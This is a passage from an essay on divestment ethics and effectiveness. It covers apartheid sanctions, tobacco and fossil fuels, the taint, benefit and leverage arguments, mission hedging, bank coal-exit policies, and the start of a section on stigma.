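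How much a university needs the consent of South African workers depends on how its sale of shares affects them. They have nothing to consent to if a hedge fund buys the shares and no factory closes, but their consent matters if the sale adds to pressure that closes factories. A campaigner who claims that divestment will weaken the government in Pretoria therefore cannot easily dismiss its effect on workers in Port Elizabeth.

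A call for sanctions can count as evidence even if the person making it had no mandate to speak for black South Africans, because a witness need only know something relevant. Luthuli and his colleagues knew which peaceful methods black people had tried and how the government had responded, but they were less well placed to know how it would respond to financial losses. The same test applies to opponents of sanctions, so Suzman's views on growth deserved a hearing even though she was not among those who would lose their jobs. It was also reasonable to ask what each witness stood to gain. Buthelezi's government depended on money from Pretoria, while ANC leaders in exile did not work in the factories that might close. COSATU's later complaint about piecemeal sanctions deserves particular weight because it came from supporters of sanctions who had seen the results.

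A request also helps outsiders answer the charge that apartheid is none of their business. In an appeal for money, British sponsors of the boycott wrote of South Africans, "They have asked for our help: we must now respond" (Altrincham, Ayer and colleagues, 1960). The request did not have to be unanimous. If two tenants are fighting and one calls for help, a neighbour may knock on the door even if the other tells him to go away.

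The neighbour still has to work out what is happening and what to do about it, so "must now respond" did not by itself show that a boycott was the right response. Buthelezi had also asked foreigners to keep investing, and those who did could cite his request. Shareholders have less need to establish their standing than the British shoppers Luthuli addressed, because they own part of the company and its conduct is already their business.

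### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Smokers had no leader like Luthuli to call for divestment on their behalf. Many wanted to quit, but that did not mean they wanted a university to sell its tobacco shares, and others resented interference. Their lack of consent was not a serious problem, because the sales did them little or no harm. Medical research had already established that cigarettes kill, so smokers' testimony wasn't needed to show it. A university's standing to act for smokers was harder to establish, because an adult who knows the risks can reasonably tell outsiders to leave him alone. Harvard's complaint about marketing to teenagers avoided this difficulty, because teenagers were too young to make that choice. Selling shares also leaves adults free to smoke, so a university needs less standing to divest than a government needs to ban cigarettes.

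Some victims of climate change can speak through their governments. Vanuatu and Tuvalu, Pacific island states at risk from rising seas, have called for a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. Their leaders have the formal authority that Luthuli lacked, but only for their own people, and some other poor countries want to develop their own oil and gas. Calling for a treaty also supports the aim of the divestment campaign, but it is not the same as asking colleges to sell shares.

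People not yet born cannot call for divestment, but campaigners don't need their testimony because climate science is better evidence about future warming. The lack of a request also does little to weaken campaigners' standing to act. The Swarthmore students expected to live with a warmer climate themselves, so they did not need an invitation to campaign. People who fear that AI could kill everyone can say much the same.

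A bigger problem is whether the people harmed by divestment consent to it. In South Africa, the black workers who might lose their jobs were also among those who would gain the vote, so their agreement could do much to justify the loss. If fossil fuel divestment works, some of the losses will fall on people such as coal miners in West Virginia, while many of those who benefit will be born long after the mines have closed. Even if future people could ask for divestment, they could not consent on the miners' behalf. Campaigners have to justify the miners' losses in another way, such as by showing that divestment prevents much greater harm or by pressing for compensation.

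## Taint and benefit: the case for not sharing in a wrong or its profits

The taint argument concerns association with a wrong, and the benefit argument concerns profit from it. Neither depends on divestment having any effect, so either could justify a sale that does not change the company or put any miner out of work.

Follesdal (2011), in *Human rights investment filters*, reports that campaigners were asking investors to pull out of the slave trade as early as the seventeenth century. He asks whether investors must avoid companies that contribute to human rights violations even when doing so "neither causes changes in the corporations, nor prevents the violations". In the same collection, *Human Rights, Corporate Complicity, and Disinvestment*, Nystuen (2011) asks in *Disinvestment on the basis of corporate contribution to human rights violations* how far companies are responsible for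 abuses connected with their business, and how far investors are responsible for the companies. An investor shares responsibility for an abuse only if the company bears some responsibility for the abuse and the investor bears some for the company.

### Sharing in a wrong

The taint argument has four steps:

1. The company is doing serious wrong.
2. Anyone who owns part of the company shares in what it does.
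3. Nobody should go on sharing in a serious wrong when there is a way out at reasonable cost.
4. Selling the shares is such a way out, so the investor should sell.

The second step needs the most defending, although many investors take it for granted. In *Professor Elroy Dimson's Actions to Achieve Inclusive Capitalism*, the finance professor Elroy Dimson says that Norway's state pension fund and religious investors who exclude certain industries believe that "as owners they are complicit".

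The philosopher Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity seems well suited to the case for not sharing in a wrong. His *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability* (2000) begins, "Participation means implication." Suppose ten people push a stranger's car off a cliff when eight could have managed it. No one person made a difference, since the car would have gone over without him. Kutz would still hold all ten accountable, because each intended to do his part in something they were doing together. Nagell (2011), in *Investor responsibility and Norway's Government Pension Fund*, calls this a participatory intention.

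But Kutz does not think shareholders take part in this way, as Nagell points out. Companies separate ownership from control, and owning shares does not involve a person in a common effort as working for the company does. Kutz concludes that shareholders do nothing wrong by owning shares and need not sell them. They still owe something towards repairing the harm a company causes, because they chose to join a venture that might cause harm. On this view, a university may keep its tobacco shares but should accept the cost when the company compensates smokers.

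Kutz's reasoning fits a teacher whose pension fund holds two thousand companies she has never heard of. It fits less well for a university that picked the shares itself and votes with management against every resolution on advertising to minors. That university is helping to run the business as it is and might well meet Kutz's own test, while a shareholder who votes for the resolutions does not. So the second step seems true of only some owners, depending on what they do with their shares.

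### Keeping the gains

The benefit argument starts from the money:

1. The company profits by wronging people.
2. Some of the profit reaches shareholders, as dividends or a higher share price.
3. Nobody should keep a gain that comes from a wrong done to someone else.
4. So shareholders should give up the gain.

The philosopher Daniel Butt has defended a version of the third step. In his example from *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, a woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to clip her hedge into a peacock. Her enemy swaps the note for another, and the gardener clips her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had planned to pay £1,000 for the same peacock but forgot to post his letter, so he comes home delighted and still has his money. Butt thinks he owes the woman that money, although he did nothing to cause the mistake.

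Butt reports that audiences divide sharply over this case. The usual worry is that people could force benefits on one another and then demand payment, as a contractor did to David Hume after repairing his house without his consent. Butt agrees that the law should not allow this, but his claim is only about the victims of a wrong. He argues that someone who condemns a theft but keeps the stolen ball that landed in his garden is inconsistent, since returning it would partly undo the theft and leave him no worse off than if the theft had never happened.

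This principle is narrower than the third step. Butt requires beneficiaries to give up a gain only where doing so lessens the effects of the wrong, so a university could not have satisfied anyone's claim by burning its tobacco dividends. Lawyers call giving up a gain disgorgement, a term the philosopher Robert Goodin uses in the title of his article *Disgorging the Fruits of Historical Wrongdoing*. Barry and Wiens (2014) cite Goodin and Butt when discussing the view that innocent beneficiaries may owe victims a remedy, and object that its defenders have neglected cases where such a duty is implausible. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen challenges the duty itself, according to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*.

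In one respect investors have a weaker excuse than the man with the peacock, because they chose their shares. Someone who invests through a fund may not know what it holds, but Butt argues in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people have a duty to examine where their advantages come from.

The argument does not lead directly to divestment, however. Suppose a university buys a tobacco share for $10 and sells it for $12 after the price rises because investors expect more people to smoke. By selling, the university collects its gain from those future cigarettes in advance. It avoids further gains but keeps the $2. If the $10 would have earned $1 elsewhere, the benefit argument suggests that the university should spend the other $1 on people harmed by smoking.

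### A medical school with tobacco shares

*Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, an article on conflicts of interest, reports advice that private foundations should not invest in tobacco or other products with well-established links to global epidemics. The health bodies that sold their tobacco shares in the 1980s acted on the same idea.

A medical school that owns shares in a cigarette company contributes no more to smoking than a hedge fund with the same holding. But the school, unlike the fund, has undertaken to protect people's health, and it teaches its students that smoking kills and treats patients with lung cancer. A patient whose doctor tells him to quit could fairly ask why the doctor's employer owns shares in a company that profits if he keeps smoking. This makes the taint argument more plausible for the school than for investors in general, even if Kutz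 is right that owning shares is not usually a way of taking part in a wrong.

The benefit argument applies to both the school and the hedge fund if selling cigarettes is wrong. It requires what *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* calls a common source, typically a wrongful act that both harms the victim and enriches the beneficiary. Selling cigarettes to a fourteen-year-old clearly qualifies. Selling them to adults who know the risks may not, if those adults are entitled to smoke. In that case, the argument would allow the school to keep most of its dividends, though the school would still have to answer the patient's question.

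A charity can also have a conflict of interest without sharing in any wrong. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation has been a leading supporter of programmes that help people stop smoking. According to the same article on global health, the foundation's endowment consisted mainly of shares in Johnson & Johnson, a leading maker of products for people who want to quit. The foundation therefore stood to gain from its own good work, which could distort its choice of programmes, but it was not profiting from anyone's illness in the way a tobacco shareholder does.

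### Second-hand shares and the next owner

A university that buys tobacco shares from another investor gives the tobacco company no money. Nagell describes two tests of causal responsibility, and the university has little or no responsibility for smoking under either. The same people would have smoked if it had not bought the shares, and its purchase hardly changed the probability that anyone would smoke.

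Kutz's example of ten people shows that someone can share in a wrong without making a difference to it, so the objection doesn't defeat the taint argument outright. But the argument then needs some other link between the university and the wrong, such as its shareholder votes or its professional role. The objection is weaker against the benefit argument, since a second-hand share pays the same dividend as a new one.

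The philosopher William Irvine offered a different reply in 1987, which Roth Tran (2017) summarises in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*. He thought that even a purchase too small to matter could be wrong, because an act is objectionable if everyone doing it would cause problems. If everyone bought tobacco shares, the price would rise and the companies could raise money more cheaply. That is a reason not to buy, but it depends on what shareholders can do together, so it belongs with the leverage argument and doesn't show that one small holding taints its owner.

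Selling shares requires a buyer, so if owning them is wrong for everyone, the seller escapes the wrong by helping someone else commit it. Irvine also discussed a principle that it is wrong to enable others to do wrong, which a sale seems to violate. The university can't avoid this by tearing up its shares, because the remaining shareholders would then own more of the company and receive more of its dividends.

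One reply is that the buyer chooses freely and would have found the shares elsewhere, which is true but sounds very like the tobacco company's own defence of selling cigarettes. The medical school can give the better reply that it is selling because of its duty to patients. A hedge fund doesn't have that duty, so it may do nothing wrong by owning the same shares. An investor who thinks nobody should own them will find the sale harder to defend, and would do better to exclude them from the start than to buy and then sell them.

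### Clean hands

The taint argument also invites the suspicion that divesting investors care mostly about themselves. In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Hill (1991) describes how people disagree about someone who denounces an injustice that no protest can stop. Some admire him because they think "one cannot stand silently by". Others suspect him of "a self-righteous desire to be, or appear, morally 'pure'". Hill traces this suspicion to the view that we should judge acts by their probable consequences.

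That view seems wrong in some cases. Suppose a prison asks a doctor to certify that an inmate is fit for another session of torture, and she knows that a colleague will sign if she refuses. Her refusal would not help the inmate, but most people would think she should refuse anyway. Her objection is to what her signature would do to him, and she need not be thinking about her own purity.

Owning a few shares is much less like signing the certificate. Some defenders of divestment talk mainly about the investor. When philosophers at Swarthmore debated fossil fuels, one argued from integrity that the college should act consistently with its values, and said that this argument "is about us as an institution", according to The Swarthmore Phoenix's *Philosophy Professors Discuss Morality of Divestment*. Colleges may also have a commercial motive. Roth Tran cites a 2016 study by Janet and Richard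 Smith, who found that less selective and more religious American colleges were more likely to invest by social criteria, and took this as a sign of branding.

Mixed motives don't make a sale wrong. The more serious form of the objection is that avoiding taint may leave other people worse off. Nagell's main complaint is that, on this argument, investors should sell whatever the overall consequences. If a medical school gives up income that would have paid for patients' care, it can't defend the sale by citing its duty to those patients without counting what they lose.

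### Spending the profits against the harm

Roth Tran, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, takes this objection furthest. She argues that a charity may do more good by holding *more* of the company it opposes than an ordinary investor would, a strategy she calls mission hedging. If tobacco shares do well when more people smoke, they will bring an anti-smoking charity the most money when it has the most smokers to help.

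Suppose a charity has $10 million to invest for a year, after which it will spend everything on a campaign to help people quit smoking. Smoking in its region is equally likely to rise, leaving 200,000 smokers, or fall, leaving 100,000. Each $1 million the campaign spends leads 1% of smokers to quit. Ordinary shares return 10% either way. Tobacco shares return 40% if smoking rises and lose 20% if it falls, which also averages 10%.

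| | Smoking rises | Smoking falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares only: money to spend | $11 million | $11 million | $11 million |
| Ordinary shares only: people who quit | 22,000 | 11,000 | 16,500 |
| Half in tobacco: money to spend | $12.5 million | $9.5 million | $11 million |
| Half in tobacco: people who quit | 25,000 | 9,500 | 17,250 |

The charity has the same amount to spend on average, but by putting half its money in tobacco it helps 750 more people quit. The advantage comes entirely from timing, since a dollar does twice as much good when there are twice as many smokers.

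In Roth Tran's model, the value of moving money from one investment to another is

E[V] × E[D] + Cov(V, D)

V is the good that an extra dollar does, and D is the difference between the two returns. E means the average, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far V and D rise and fall together. In the example, an extra $1 million persuades 2,000 people to quit when tobacco returns 30 percentage points more than ordinary shares, and 1,000 when it returns 30 points less. The average difference in return is zero, so the first term is zero. The covariance is (2,000 × 0.3 − 1,000 × 0.3) ÷ 2, or 150 people for each $1 million moved. The charity moved $5 million, which gives the 750.

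In this example, tobacco shares could return nothing on average, either gaining or losing 30%, and the charity would do as well as if it had avoided them. But the advantage would vanish if its investment caused about 840 more people to smoke in either outcome. Roth Tran thinks such effects are unlikely at the scale most charities invest.

The strategy also depends on tobacco profits closely following smoking, and they may not. Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek (2024), in *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments*, studied nine large tobacco companies and found that cigarette sales fell steadily from 2008 to 2023. If a company can keep its profits up by raising prices as sales fall, its shares may do well while people are giving up smoking, and the charity gets its extra money when it needs it least. Roth Tran also notes that the charity's staff might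 work less hard against a company whose success pays their salaries.

Her full model does account for taint, by including donations lost because of objectionable investments and the discomfort a charity or its managers feel about holding them. But this treats taint as one more drawback to weigh against the 750 people. Someone who accepts the taint argument may think a charity should not take part in a wrong even to raise money for its victims, which would make the discomfort irrelevant.

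Roth Tran suggests that a charity could use stock options, which can pay out when a share price rises, instead of owning the shares. This would largely answer the taint argument, since the charity would own no part of the company and have no vote in it, but it would profit from smoking just as much. Butt's principle seems to permit this profit if the charity spends it on people the tobacco companies have wronged. By that standard, such a charity does better than a university that sells its shares and keeps the gain. A university that spends its tobacco dividends on a new library can't use the same defence.

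### A wrong, a share in it or an expected gain

The taint argument requires an existing wrong for the investor to share in, though the injury can come later. A carmaker that knowingly sells cars with faulty brakes is doing wrong before the first crash, and an owner who backs the decision shares in that wrong. If the company only might do wrong next year, its owners have nothing to share in yet. They may still have good reason to sell, but that reason would have to be the risk of becoming complicit, which depends on how likely the wrong is.

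Butt's version of the benefit argument requires a wrong, a victim and an actual gain. Share prices complicate this, because they rise as soon as investors expect higher profits. Suppose an investor buys a tobacco share at $10 and sells it at $12 after news that the company plans to advertise to teenagers. If the company drops the plan, the $2 came from a buyer who guessed wrong, and the investor owes smokers nothing. If the plan goes ahead, the investor has profited from it, even though he sold before any teenager saw an advertisement.

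Mission hedging requires only an expected gain that tends to come when the harm is greatest. The charity need not own part of the company, or even think the company is doing anything wrong. By the same reasoning, a flood-relief charity might hold shares in a pump manufacturer.

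## Leverage: whether refusing capital changes what a company does

The leverage argument depends on the claim that a company short of willing investors will drop some of its plans. Economists can test this claim, unlike those behind the taint and benefit arguments.

### From a sale to a cancelled project

Suppose the owners of a fifth of all capital refuse to hold coal shares. Somebody still has to own every share, so the remaining investors must hold 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as many as before. They already had as many as they wanted at the old price, so the price has to fall before they will take more. If a share that earns $1 a year falls from $10 to $9.50, a buyer's expected return rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

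The company must now offer the same return to anyone who finances a new mine, because investors could otherwise get it by buying existing coal shares. Say the mine costs $100 million and should earn $10 million a year indefinitely. If the company's cost of capital is 9.9%, those earnings are worth $101 million today and the company builds the mine. At 10.1% they are worth $99 million and it doesn't. A mine that should earn $15 million a year would go ahead at either rate, so refusing capital stops only projects that were barely worth doing.

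The remaining investors demand a higher return for the extra risk they bear, but most of a company's risks hardly matter to them. If a mine floods, an investor with shares in 500 companies will barely notice, even if she holds a quarter more of that company than she used to. A fall in demand for coal matters more because it hits every coal company at once. A recession hits coal companies too, but it also hits other companies, so she can offset that part of the risk by holding slightly fewer of their shares. She needs a higher return only for the risk she can't spread or offset, which is the risk specific to the industry as a whole.

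In a standard model, where all investors tolerate risk equally and the refused shares are about as volatile as the market, the required return rises by roughly

market premium × d × (1 − ρ²) × q/(1 − q)

The market premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. The refused companies make up a fraction d of the stock market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies. The investors who refuse hold a fraction q of all capital, so everyone else has to hold an extra amount, q/(1 − q). If ρ were 1, other shares would be perfect substitutes for the refused ones and the refusal would have no effect.

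*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates the effect for the United States from the same three quantities. It puts q at less than 2% and d at about a quarter, and finds that ρ is very high. On these figures, divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company raising $100 million would have to earn an extra $4,400 a year.

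The table below applies the formula above to larger values of q. It assumes a market premium of six percentage points, a d of 25% and a ρ of 0.93. When q is 2%, these values give almost the same result as Berk and van Binsbergen's.

| Share of capital that refuses | Holdings of everyone else | Rise in required return |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times as much | 0.4 basis points |
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1 basis point |
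| 20% | 1.25 times | 5 basis points |
| 50% | 2 times | 20 basis points |
| 80% | 5 times | 81 basis points |

The effect is also small when a campaign targets a narrower industry. Tobacco shares probably move less closely with the market than a broad group of polluters does, so they have poorer substitutes, but they also make up far less of an investor's portfolio. With a d of 1% and a ρ of 0.6, the required return would rise by only about one basis point if investors holding 20% of capital refused to own them.

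### How many investors it takes

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially responsible investors would need to account for over 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner gave a more optimistic estimate in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (2001). In their model, green investors avoid polluting companies, which leaves fewer shareholders to share the risk, so the companies' shares are cheaper and their capital costs more. A company will pay to clean up and win back the green investors once the saving on capital exceeds the cost of cleaning up. Using figures they considered reasonable, they found that this requires just over 20% of investors to be green. At the time, green investors held at most 10% of funds.

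These thresholds differ partly because they measure different things. Above 20%, the first polluter finds it worthwhile to reform, whereas 80% is the point at which capital becomes much more expensive for polluters in general. But at 20%, the cost of capital in the table rises by only five basis points, which would justify only a very cheap reform. The lower threshold therefore probably also depends on green shares being a poorer substitute for polluting ones than Berk and van Binsbergen found.

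Berk and van Binsbergen also checked their prediction against share prices, using the FTSE USA 4 Good Index, which the world's largest social index fund tracks. When a company enters or leaves the index because its social or environmental record has changed, funds that follow the index must buy or sell its shares. In their data, these changes had little effect on the company's share price or cost of capital.

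One reply is that q may be larger than they think. In the model, q depends on the total wealth of the investors who refuse, not on the value of the shares they sell, so for this purpose fossil fuel campaigners are right to count the whole $40 trillion belonging to institutions that have pledged to divest. But a pledge that covers only coal adds nothing to q for oil, and no pledge counts until the institution acts on it.

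A better reply is that managers decide which projects go ahead using their own estimate of the company's cost of capital, which may differ from anything an economist can infer from share prices. *Climate Capitalists* collects these estimates from companies' conference calls and finds that they predict how much companies later invest. Greener and browner companies gave similar figures until 2016, when sustainable investing began to surge. If managers overreact to investors' preferences, divestment could change their decisions even though it hardly affects share prices. That makes the 0.44 basis point figure less conclusive, but overreaction is a weak basis for a campaign because good economic advice would correct it.

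### South African shares and South African loans

In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan examined how markets responded to announcements of anti-apartheid pressure from legislators or shareholders, and to companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa. If investors expected a company to lose capital or business because of the pressure, its share price should have fallen when the news came out. The announcements had little discernible effect on banks and companies with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets.

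The study attributes the first result to how little business these companies did in South Africa. If the country provided 1% of a company's profits, losing all of that profit would take about 1% off the share price, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's price movement. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a similar campaign would do to a company that depended on the business under attack. Studies of announcements also miss price changes that occurred earlier because investors expected the news. A pension fund's decision to sell might come after months of public argument, by which time any effect on the price would already have occurred.

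Neither point fully explains why South Africa's own markets barely responded, because companies there did much of their business in the country. That weak response is the study's most discouraging finding for anyone who thinks selling shares in General Motors put financial pressure on the South African government.

Many American companies left South Africa, but the study by Teoh and colleagues suggests that expensive capital did not drive them out. They had other reasons, including unrest, a weak South African economy, and American cities that preferred suppliers with no business there. The study also found weak evidence that institutions held more of a company's shares after it left. Some institutions may have been rewarding companies for leaving, though too few for the effect to show clearly in share prices.

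When Chase Manhattan and other banks refused to renew their South African loans in the summer of 1985, the effect was far more visible than that of share sales. Within about five weeks, the South African government had suspended repayment of foreign debt. A company owes nothing to shareholders who sell, and it can ignore a low share price until it next wants to issue shares, but a borrower whose bank will not renew a loan must repay it in full when it falls due. Much of South Africa's foreign debt was short-term, so many borrowers faced these deadlines at the same time.

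Refusals also spread differently among lenders than among shareholders. Selling shares lowers their price, which gives other investors a reason to buy. But when one bank calls in its loans, other banks have a reason to do the same, because the borrower may soon be unable to pay and the first to ask are the most likely to be repaid. Chase could therefore set off a crisis in South Africa without supplying most of the country's credit.

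It is harder to say how much campaigners influenced Chase's decision. Chase acted within days of the state of emergency, when any lender had reason to worry about its money, and a bank unconcerned about apartheid might have done the same. But after almost two decades of campaigns against bank lending, banks that lent to South Africa faced protests, which may have made Chase quicker to leave. The episode is good evidence that refusing credit can badly hurt a borrower, but much weaker evidence that campaigners can get banks to refuse it.

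### Banks and coal

Coal provides a better test because banks announced policies against financing it, and researchers can compare borrowers that relied heavily on those banks with borrowers that relied on them less. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) identified 82 banks that issued such policies between 2014 and 2021. Banks with policies had previously provided 60% of the coal industry's debt financing.

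The policies varied widely, so Green and Vallee gave each a score from zero to one according to how many kinds of coal financing it would ban. The Japanese bank MUFG, which ruled out financing only for new coal power plants and mountaintop removal mining, scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93. Its policy banned finance for new and expanded mines and plants, and phased out lending to companies that earned more than a set share of their revenue from coal. That limit fell from 50% in 2020 to 10% in 2030.

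Companies that lost their banks might have been in decline anyway, so Green and Vallee measured each company's exposure to the policies by the banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before any of the policies existed. For example, one coal company might always have borrowed from Barclays, and another of similar size in the same country from MUFG. Any national law or fall in the price of gas should affect both, so if the first borrows less after Barclays adopts its policy, the policy is the likely cause.

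They found that a company with one standard deviation more exposure to the policies issued about 20% less debt a year, with no sign that companies made up the difference by turning to new banks or issuing shares. After 2015, a coal plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in any year. Before 2015, when the policies were not yet in force, exposure did not predict closure.

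The finance chief of Whitehaven, an Australian coal company, said in 2020 that its banking relationships were strong, but in 2023 he said that it was increasingly difficult for a coal producer to attract outside funding.

The results have two weak points. Five banks account for 88% of the weight in the main estimate, so anything peculiar to those banks' customers could distort it. And the fall in borrowing was concentrated among mining companies, whereas the evidence on closures comes from power plants. Green and Vallee suggest that power companies kept borrowing to move into other kinds of energy. That could explain the mismatch, since a company can close a coal plant and borrow to build a wind farm in the same year, but it would also mean that a shortage of money was not the only reason plants closed.

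Banks' coal exit policies have had a smaller effect on the climate than on coal companies. The 2024 draft of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* estimated that the policies avoided about one gigaton of greenhouse gas emissions, not counting emissions from whatever replaced the closed plants. The published version gives 0.62 gigaton. Even the draft projected that existing policies would achieve only 12% of the cut in coal-power emissions needed by 2050 for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 2°C.

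Other studies of banks are less encouraging. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2022) found that bank policies against lending to companies engaged in mountaintop removal coal mining led to no meaningful change. Green and Vallee say that the banks in that study do not seem to have followed their own policies. They also cite research on Operation Choke Point, in which the US Justice Department pressed banks to drop certain customers. Only a few banks took part, and the customers replaced them completely.

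Coal companies may yet find other sources of capital too. Private equity firms have bought into old American coal plants in search of short-term profits, according to Capital & Main's *Dirty Money*, and they disclose much less about their finances than banks do. Green and Vallee think private equity's role is small so far, citing an estimate that private, institutional and foreign owners hold only 11% of American coal capacity.

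Banks can also change their minds. Between December 2024 and March 2025, many large banks left the Net Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with climate goals. *Net growth via more coal power* (Oplas, 2025), a newspaper column that welcomed the departures, lists six American banks, several Canadian banks and three Japanese banks, including MUFG. Leaving the alliance does not cancel a bank's coal policy, but a coal plant runs for decades, and its owner has less reason to close it if he expects the banks to lend again in five years.

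### Could costlier capital make a company worse?

If divestment works, it raises the cost of capital for the companies that do the most harm, and some of those companies need capital to become less harmful. Suppose a power company could replace an old boiler for $50 million and save $6 million a year in fuel. At a cost of capital of 10%, the savings are worth $60 million, so the company buys the new boiler and pollutes less. At 13%, they are worth about $46 million, so it keeps the old one.

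In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measure impact elasticity, the change in a company's environmental impact when its cost of capital changes. They find that cheaper capital does little to improve companies that are already green, but costlier capital makes polluting ones significantly worse. These effects do not cancel out, because polluters emit so much more that a 1% change at a heavy polluter matters far more than a 100% change at a typical green company. They also complain that investors give polluters little credit for improving, a problem that rewarding the better companies within each industry might solve.

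This conflicts with Green and Vallee's findings, at least for coal. Emissions fell even at the plants that stayed open, probably because their owners ran them less. One possible explanation is that the bank policies limited how much companies could borrow, whereas Hartzmark and Shue study changes in the cost of borrowing. A company may put off a new boiler if borrowing becomes more expensive, but it may have to shut the plant if it can't borrow at all. Another possible explanation is that coal offers fewer ways to clean up than most industries. An oil refinery can fix leaks and burn less fuel, while a coal plant emits carbon dioxide for as long as it burns coal. Hartzmark and Shue's warning therefore seems most relevant to campaigns against companies that could improve while staying in the same business.

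Hartzmark and Shue's argument and Berk and van Binsbergen's objection also can't both hold at full strength. The power company keeps its old boiler only if its cost of capital rises by more than two percentage points, which is over 400 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate of the effect of divestment. If they are right, selling polluters' shares does almost no good and almost no harm. Hartzmark and Shue seem to have become a little more cautious too. In their 2023 draft they wrote that this kind of investing "may be counterproductive", while in the 2026 version they write that it contains "a counterproductive channel", which allows for other channels that help.

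### Selling or voting

An investor who sells shares gives up the chance to vote them. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling with voting in a model where companies harm outsiders and some investors care about that harm. In the model, voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling does so only if every investor is significantly socially responsible.

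Even a shareholder who cares only a little about other people can have reason to vote to prevent harm. A company could, for example, spend $10 million to prevent $50 million of harm to its neighbours. A shareholder with 1% of the company would lose $100,000 if it did. When she votes, she is choosing between losing that $100,000 and letting the whole $50 million of harm happen, so she will vote to prevent it if she cares more about a dollar of harm to someone else than about a fifth of a cent of her own money. If she sells instead, she can expect only a tiny effect on the company, because a less scrupulous investor will buy her shares, so selling is attractive only to people who care a great deal.

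Broccardo and colleagues find that selling becomes more effective than voting if most investors are purely selfish, because they will always outvote an investor who cares about social harm, although neither strategy generally produces the best outcome. Votes are also less powerful in practice than in the model. Somebody has to propose the right resolution, many resolutions do not bind the managers, and at some companies the founders hold most of the votes. Few shareholders of a cigarette company will vote to stop selling cigarettes, no matter how concerned they are about smoking.

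Investors who keep their shares often fail to use their votes. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2022) found that socially responsible investment funds picked companies that already polluted less and treated workers better. The funds did not significantly change what those companies did, and rarely seemed to try through shareholder proposals. A university that keeps its shares to engage with companies, but hands them to a fund like this, gives up the moral distance of selling without gaining influence through voting.

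*Influence without Activism* gives more support for keeping the shares. It found that companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions when environmentally minded public pension funds came to own more of their shares, while changes in other funds' ownership had no such effect. The pension funds did not file more proposals or vote against more directors, so managers may simply have been trying to please their owners. If so, a green pension fund that sells its oil shares could lose some influence even if it never used its vote. It is unclear why pension funds would have this effect when the funds in Heath and colleagues' study did not. Managers may take more notice of pension funds because these funds will probably still be shareholders in twenty years.

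Berk and van Binsbergen also favour voting, and suggest that socially conscious investors consider buying shares in harmful companies to get more votes, up to a majority. *The Ethical Investor* rules this out, but its objection matters little to someone who wants results and is not worried about taint.

### New money, few substitutes, and credit before shares

Refusing capital is most likely to change what a company does when the company needs new money. Tobacco companies mostly don't, because cigarette sales cover their factories and advertising and leave a surplus, much of which goes to shareholders. They could go on selling cigarettes even if every bank and every buyer of new shares refused them. A company building a coal plant is more likely to need outside money, because it has to pay for the whole plant before it sells any electricity.

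Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to finance a profitable project achieves little, even in the primary market, where companies raise new money, because another investor will step in. They think investors do more good by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, since nobody else will. Their argument about profitable projects is strongest when outsiders can easily judge an investment, as with shares in a large listed company. But a bank that has lent to a mining company for twenty years knows things about it that a new lender would need months to learn. That helps explain why coal companies did not quickly replace the banks that left, though they might have if only a few had left.

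The same reasoning favours approaching lenders before shareholders. The American campaign against apartheid started with a small group of banks that lent directly to the South African government. When students later demanded that colleges sell their shares in General Motors, they could recruit far more people, since nearly every college had an endowment and few students had any say over a bank. But the colleges were selling second-hand shares in a company that did little of its business in South Africa, so their sales had almost no financial leverage over apartheid.

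A young company that spends more than it earns is more vulnerable to investors' refusal than General Motors was, because it must keep raising new money. If its prospects look good enough, however, other investors will replace those who refuse.

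## Stigma: how divestment affects reputation, politics and law

Harvard sold its tobacco shares in 1990 and announced the sale. The stigma argument is that such an announcement can hurt the industry even if other investors buy the shares. A graduate who reads it may turn down a job at a cigarette company, and a senator who used to defend the industry may decide that doing so now loses too many votes. If enough people react this way, legislators can pass restrictions that the industry would once have blocked, even if its share price never falls.

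### From a label to a law

Ansar and colleagues argue that a public sale by a few investors matters mainly because it makes many neutral investors less sure that the company will keep earning as much as it does. They reject the simpler view that divestment changes a company's conduct by causing it financial hardship.

Suppose a coal company earns $10 a share every year and investors require a return of 10%, so each share is worth $100. A campaign then persuades them that there is a one-in-ten chance of a tax that would halve the company's earnings. Expected earnings fall to $9.50 a share, and the price falls to $95. By contrast, Berk and van Binsbergen estimated that the direct effect of divestment is to raise the required return by 0.44 basis points, which would lower the price by about four cents. A campaign could roughly match that by raising the probability of the tax by 0.1 percentage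 points.

This makes it plausible that indirect effects outweigh direct ones, as Ansar and colleagues claim. But the example assumes that the campaign makes the tax more likely, which is the hard part to show.

Their explanation of how it might do so relies on research into stigma. A company can have a bad reputation all by itself, for late deliveries, say. A stigma attaches to it as a member of a group, such as cigarette makers, and carries dislike or even disgust. Ansar and colleagues adapt a six-stage account of stigma from the management scholars Devers, Dewett and Belsito. Applied to tobacco, it runs roughly as follows:

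1. Campaigners blame cigarette makers for deaths and for marketing to children.
2. The companies reply that smokers choose freely, and the public rejects the reply.
3. People try to make sense of the dispute and decide what kind of companies these are.
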